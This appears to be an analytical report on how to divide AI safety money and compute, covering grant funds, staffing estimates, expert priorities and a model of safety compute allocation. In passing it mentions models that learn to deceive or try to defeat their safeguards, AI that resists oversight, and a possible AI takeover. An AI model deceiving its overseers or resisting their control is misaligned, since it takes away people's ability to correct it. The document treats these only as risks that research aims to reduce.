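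The £27 million in the UK's Alignment Project is partly government money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Microsoft and others added more, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first grants went to projects in eight countries. The total covers grants for alignment research but not the AI Security Institute's spending on its own staff and on testing models.

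Some AI safety funders are short of money, while others are short of people to lead projects. The blogger thezvi (2025) advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports many AI safety groups. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he writes that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but that by 2025 many good applicants were outgrowing what the fund could support. In 2026, by contrast, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* was looking for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". An extra million dollars would probably achieve more at a fund that is turning away good applicants than at one still looking for people to lead projects.

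Much more money may be coming. Stan says another $40 billion a year depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. That is more than 60 times what Tuna and Moskovitz gave to all causes in fiscal 2025, so a funder shouldn't plan around it until donors have committed it.

### People and computing power inside companies

The best recent estimate of staffing covers only "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on its own outputs. In its third annual review of technical AI safety, Arb Research puts the number of full-time equivalents doing this work at more than 500 "in some sense". The training teams at most AI companies do it.

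That estimate is hard to reconcile with Transformer's figures, which imply that about 600 people were working full-time on catastrophic AI risks in 2025. The two counts probably use different definitions. Someone who trains a model to follow instructions better is improving a product and may also be making it safer, so whether they count as a safety worker is a matter of judgement. Arb's reviewers also used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. They left out security, misuse, policy and resilience, so we can't use their review to judge whether alignment has too many people compared with those fields.

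The largest group works on iterative alignment. According to Arb, the case for this approach assumes that AI progress will be fairly smooth, that making models capable is harder than aligning them, and that models won't easily learn to deceive. Other approaches prepare for worse cases. AI control researchers, for example, assume that a model is trying to defeat its safeguards, and look for ways to get useful work from it anyway. Five hundred people working on iterative alignment may therefore add little protection if models turn out to be deceptive.

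Computing power is somewhat easier to measure. In the week when safety work used 6% of Anthropic's research compute, it used 12% of the compute for AI-driven research, according to The Indian Express. Both figures depend on how Anthropic labelled the work, and neither shows how much compute went to each risk.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, Anthropic spent about $360 million on safety compute in six months, roughly ten times the Alignment Project's total funding. The true figure could be quite different, because the calculation applies one week's share to half a year and treats all internal use as research.

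The Alignment Project's fund is even smaller compared with what OpenAI plans to spend on compute. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would spend as much as the whole fund about every six hours.

Some people have proposed fixed shares for safety. Gan cites a 2024 article in *Science* in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, on aligning AI that is far more capable than people. Anthropic's 6% is well below both, although the three figures measure different things. A fixed share is easier to check than a claim about marginal benefit, but a company could meet it by doing safety work that also improves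 its products.

### What experts recommend

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is the broadest recent statement of research priorities. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of leading AI companies, government institutes and universities.

The consensus divides research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and making society more resilient. Resilience became a separate area in 2026 because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. It also names three needs that recent events have made critical: preventing and withstanding misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse material; safety for models with downloadable weights, which trail the best closed models by an estimated 3 to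 12 months; and testing and controlling AI systems that resist oversight.

The summary for policymakers lists research priorities for cyber misuse, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health and other areas, but doesn't rank them or indicate which area should get the next researcher. This is understandable because more than 100 people had to accept the document, and each could add a favourite topic more easily than remove someone else's. For a funder, it is more useful as a list of possible projects than as a guide to dividing a budget.

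Its comments on what holds each area back are more useful. For child safety, Casper and Mindermann say the science is fairly mature and the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, limited adoption and safeguards that users can easily remove. Another detection method might therefore achieve less than persuading companies to use an existing one. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, some of the best opportunities are in incentives and enforcement, which a research-only budget would not fund.

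They consider careful filtering of training data the hardest safeguard to remove from open models after release. They also recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA.

In an informal survey at the Existential Security Summit, just 16 respondents ranked nine areas by priority. They imagined assigning a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them.

| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
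| 2 | Misaligned AI that seeks power |
| 3 (tied) | AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making |
| 3 (tied) | Governance after AI reaches human-level general abilities |
| 5 | Biological risk |
| 6 | AI character |
| 7 | AI wellbeing and rights |
| 8 | Acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot communicate) |
| 9 | Space governance |

The question was well chosen because it asked where one more person should go instead of which risk is largest. Biological risk could be larger than the areas above it and still rank fifth if it already has more people or is harder to reduce. But the respondents chose to take part, and people at another conference might have ranked the areas quite differently. Dung and Mai based their research priorities on an analysis of how alignment techniques fail, so those priorities don't settle how alignment compares with other fields either.

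### Misalignment or concentration of power?

The top two places in that survey reflect a dispute. For years, people who worry about the far future focused on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Some now want to move effort towards preventing a small group of people from using AI to seize or keep extreme power.

Their main argument is that work on concentration of power is understaffed. One supporter of the change estimates that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into concentration of power. Supporters also point out that today's models understand human wishes better than many people expected ten years ago, which makes alignment look more promising. They think the speed of AI progress favours a power grab, because ambitious people have time to plan one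 but governments may not have time to adapt. Some add that American political institutions are in a worse state than they had expected by now.

Sceptics doubt that the two risks are of similar size. They argue that extinction is permanent, while the effects of most political events fade over years or centuries. Dictators die, and new technology has often upset the balance of power. Supporters reply that advanced AI could remove some of these limits, for example by keeping a dictator alive indefinitely.

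The two sides also disagree about what misaligned AI would do. The supporter who made the staffing estimate thinks humanity would have a better than 50% chance of surviving a loss of power to AI, and perhaps 80% or more. Keeping people alive would take a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, so even a slight reason might be enough for an AI to do it. Others think extinction would be the most likely result.

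The same supporter gives a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that an event by then will meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation. The first figure counts a future run by misaligned AI as a continuation of life from Earth, so it doesn't mean that an AI takeover is unlikely or harmless. The second includes events whose effects nobody could predict, and the supporter accepts that the chance of an event people can usefully act on is lower.

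Whether a disaster's effects last can change where the next researcher would do the most good, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose misalignment has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and concentration of power a 2% chance, with equal harms and equal difficulty. Misalignment has received 30 times as much work, and returns are logarithmic, so the value of the next researcher is proportional to the risk divided by the effort so far. One more researcher then does six times as much good on concentration of power as on misalignment. But if only one in ten of the prevented power grabs would have had lasting effects, that ratio falls from 6 to 0.6, and misalignment becomes the better choice.

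The staffing estimate is too wide to show which risk is the better choice. With the same discount for effects that fade, concentration of power is twice as good a choice as misalignment if misalignment has received 100 times as much work, but only a fifth as good if it has received ten times as much. The estimate also covers only two communities, and leaves out the judges, journalists, election officials and competition regulators who work against concentrated power, though few of them focus on AI. Including them would narrow the staffing gap between the two risks.

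The case for moving some effort to the problem is fairly strong, because very few people specialise in it and the first ones could find out how tractable it is, but the case for moving most effort there is much weaker. Some of the recent interest may also have causes largely unrelated to the size of the risk, such as the upheaval on OpenAI's board, political division in the United States, or more people worrying about concentration of power than about extinction. Some projects could help with both misalignment and misuse. For example, protecting whistleblowers at AI companies could help expose a misaligned model or a plan to misuse one.

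### How one funder's choice depends on the others

A funder that ignores other funders' commitments can make the overall division worse, even if its split would be the best one for a sole funder. In the three-risk example, suppose another funder has already committed five of the ten units to A. Giving the remaining five to B would reduce the total risk to 4.48%. Dividing them as if there were no other funder would give A another 1.7 units and B 3.3, leaving the total risk at 4.86%.

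Crowding out occurs when one funder's grant leads another to withdraw money. If a share d of the grant is offset in this way, then

real benefit = benefit of the grant − d × (benefit of the grant − benefit of the other funder's money in its new use)

Suppose a grant would remove 0.25 percentage points of risk, but half of it replaces another funder's money. That funder then spends the freed money on work that removes only 0.1 points per grant of the original size. The net benefit is 0.175 points. If the other funder's next choice is just as good, crowding out doesn't reduce the benefit.

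OpenAI says its contribution to the Alignment Project simply increases the number of approved projects the fund can support, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. At the fund's average of about £450,000 per project, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for 12 more. The fund gains that many projects only if the government and the other donors give as much as they would have without OpenAI.

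Free-riding is the opposite problem, in which everyone waits for somebody else to pay. Suppose research on a new safeguard would cost $10 million and save each of five AI companies $4 million. The total benefit is $20 million, but no company would spend $10 million to save itself $4 million. Either the companies have to share the cost or an outside funder has to pay it.

Companies also underfund safety when other people would suffer most of the harm. Suppose a product's expected harm is $1 billion, and each $1 million spent on safety removes about 5% of what remains. The best amount for society is $78 million, at which point another dollar would prevent only one dollar of harm. If the company bears only a tenth of the harm, it will stop at $32 million, leaving $200 million of expected harm instead of $20 million.

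An outside funder can't fix this by paying for more of the same work. If the funder contributes $20 million, the company can cut its own spending from $32 million to $12 million and leave the total unchanged. Outside money adds protection only once it exceeds $32 million. Liability rules that made the company pay for more of the harm would work better, as would funding work the company wouldn't buy at all, such as independent checks on its claims.

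Competition makes underfunding worse. Anthropic's founders have called for slower AI development, but thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that it won't slow down alone. It will admit outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but it wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival that creates the same danger. Funders therefore have a reason to pay for work on agreements between companies, even though such work doesn't make any particular model safer.

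Funders and researchers also differ in what they do best. OpenAI argues that AI companies are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of compute, while outside researchers can explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans. This division suits OpenAI, but the principle of comparative advantage supports it. Suppose $1 million buys ten useful experiments or four useful theoretical results at a company, and one experiment or three theoretical results at a university. The company is better at both, but the university should do the theory because it gives up only a third of an experiment for each theoretical result, while the company gives up two and a half.

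Many funders' wealth depends on AI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of the largest donors have much of their money in AI, as do the AI company employees who donate their own shares. He asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude had estimated a 10% chance, and said their own guess would have been higher.

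Such a crash would shrink many safety budgets at once, much like safeguards with a common cause of failure. A funder whose money doesn't depend on AI could prepare to rescue the best projects. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that the loss might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be much less valuable if AI had slowed down. That is plausible for research on future systems, but criminals could keep using the models that already exist.

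### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (November 2026) compares taking compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. The measure is how much risk each option removes per unit of service that customers lose.

The model covers an 18-month period that starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. At the start, capability research gets 50% of one company's compute, safety gets 5% and customers get 45%. Total compute doubles every six months. In the model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control, and its monthly risk is

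risk per month = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of operating AI at a given level of capability for a month, k is the danger of each step to a higher level, and S is safety knowledge. Knowledge accumulates over time and reduces all later risk by the same proportion. Adding up the monthly risk over the whole period gives H, and

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

In the baseline, taking compute for safety work from capability research cuts risk by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers. Taking it from customers doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous level but also means the company spends more months at that level.

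How much customers lose from slower research depends on what happens to the chips freed when capability research ends. If customers could use all of these chips at once, their share would jump from 45% to 95%, and they would lose a lot with each month of delay. If they could use none, their share would stay at 45%, and they would lose much less. The threshold is 63.5%, so customers should give up the compute in the first case, and capability research should contribute as well in the second.

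A regulator in the model limits customers' loss to 11.5% of the service they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth. If safety gets a constant share of compute and any increase comes only from customers, that share can rise to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If safety gets more than a third of the compute at first and less later, the probability falls to 51%. Early safety research is more valuable because its results reduce all later risk, and customers lose less because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage.

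Starting from 25%, the same kind of policy lowers the probability to 14%. In both cases it removes just under half of the accumulated risk H. The fall from 75% looks larger only because there is more risk to remove.

The table shows the probabilities of catastrophe left by the best policies Gan tested, starting from 75%.

| Limit on customers' loss of service | Only customers give up compute | Research can too, and customers can use all the released chips | Research can too, and customers can use none of them |
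|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

With the smallest limit, it hardly matters where the compute comes from, as long as safety research gets it early. As the limit grows, capability research becomes a more important source.

These results come from conditional scenarios and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's scenario and made assumptions about how risk grows and how quickly safety research reduces it. Another assumption is that the danger ends with the 18-month period. In one test where the danger continued beyond that period, a policy with fixed shares left a 99% probability of catastrophe.

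Who should give up the compute also depends on facts that nobody has measured well. If capability research starts with more than about 64% of the compute instead of 50%, it should be the one to give some up, regardless of what customers can use later. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that capability research should give up compute at Anthropic.

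But that 73% includes free users and safety research. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access accounted for at most $640 million of the $8.95 billion total, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use. Subtracting 6% of that for safety leaves about 62%, just below the point where the answer changes. The 62% is a minimum, but it also includes internal use that may have nothing to do with capability research, so the accounts don't settle the question. OpenAI's figures don't either, since estimates of the share it spent on research and development fell from about three-quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025.

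To apply the result, a regulator would need to know how much compute goes to each use and whether the safety research also makes models more capable. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for independent auditors, but Gan points out that it does not set how much compute must go to safety.
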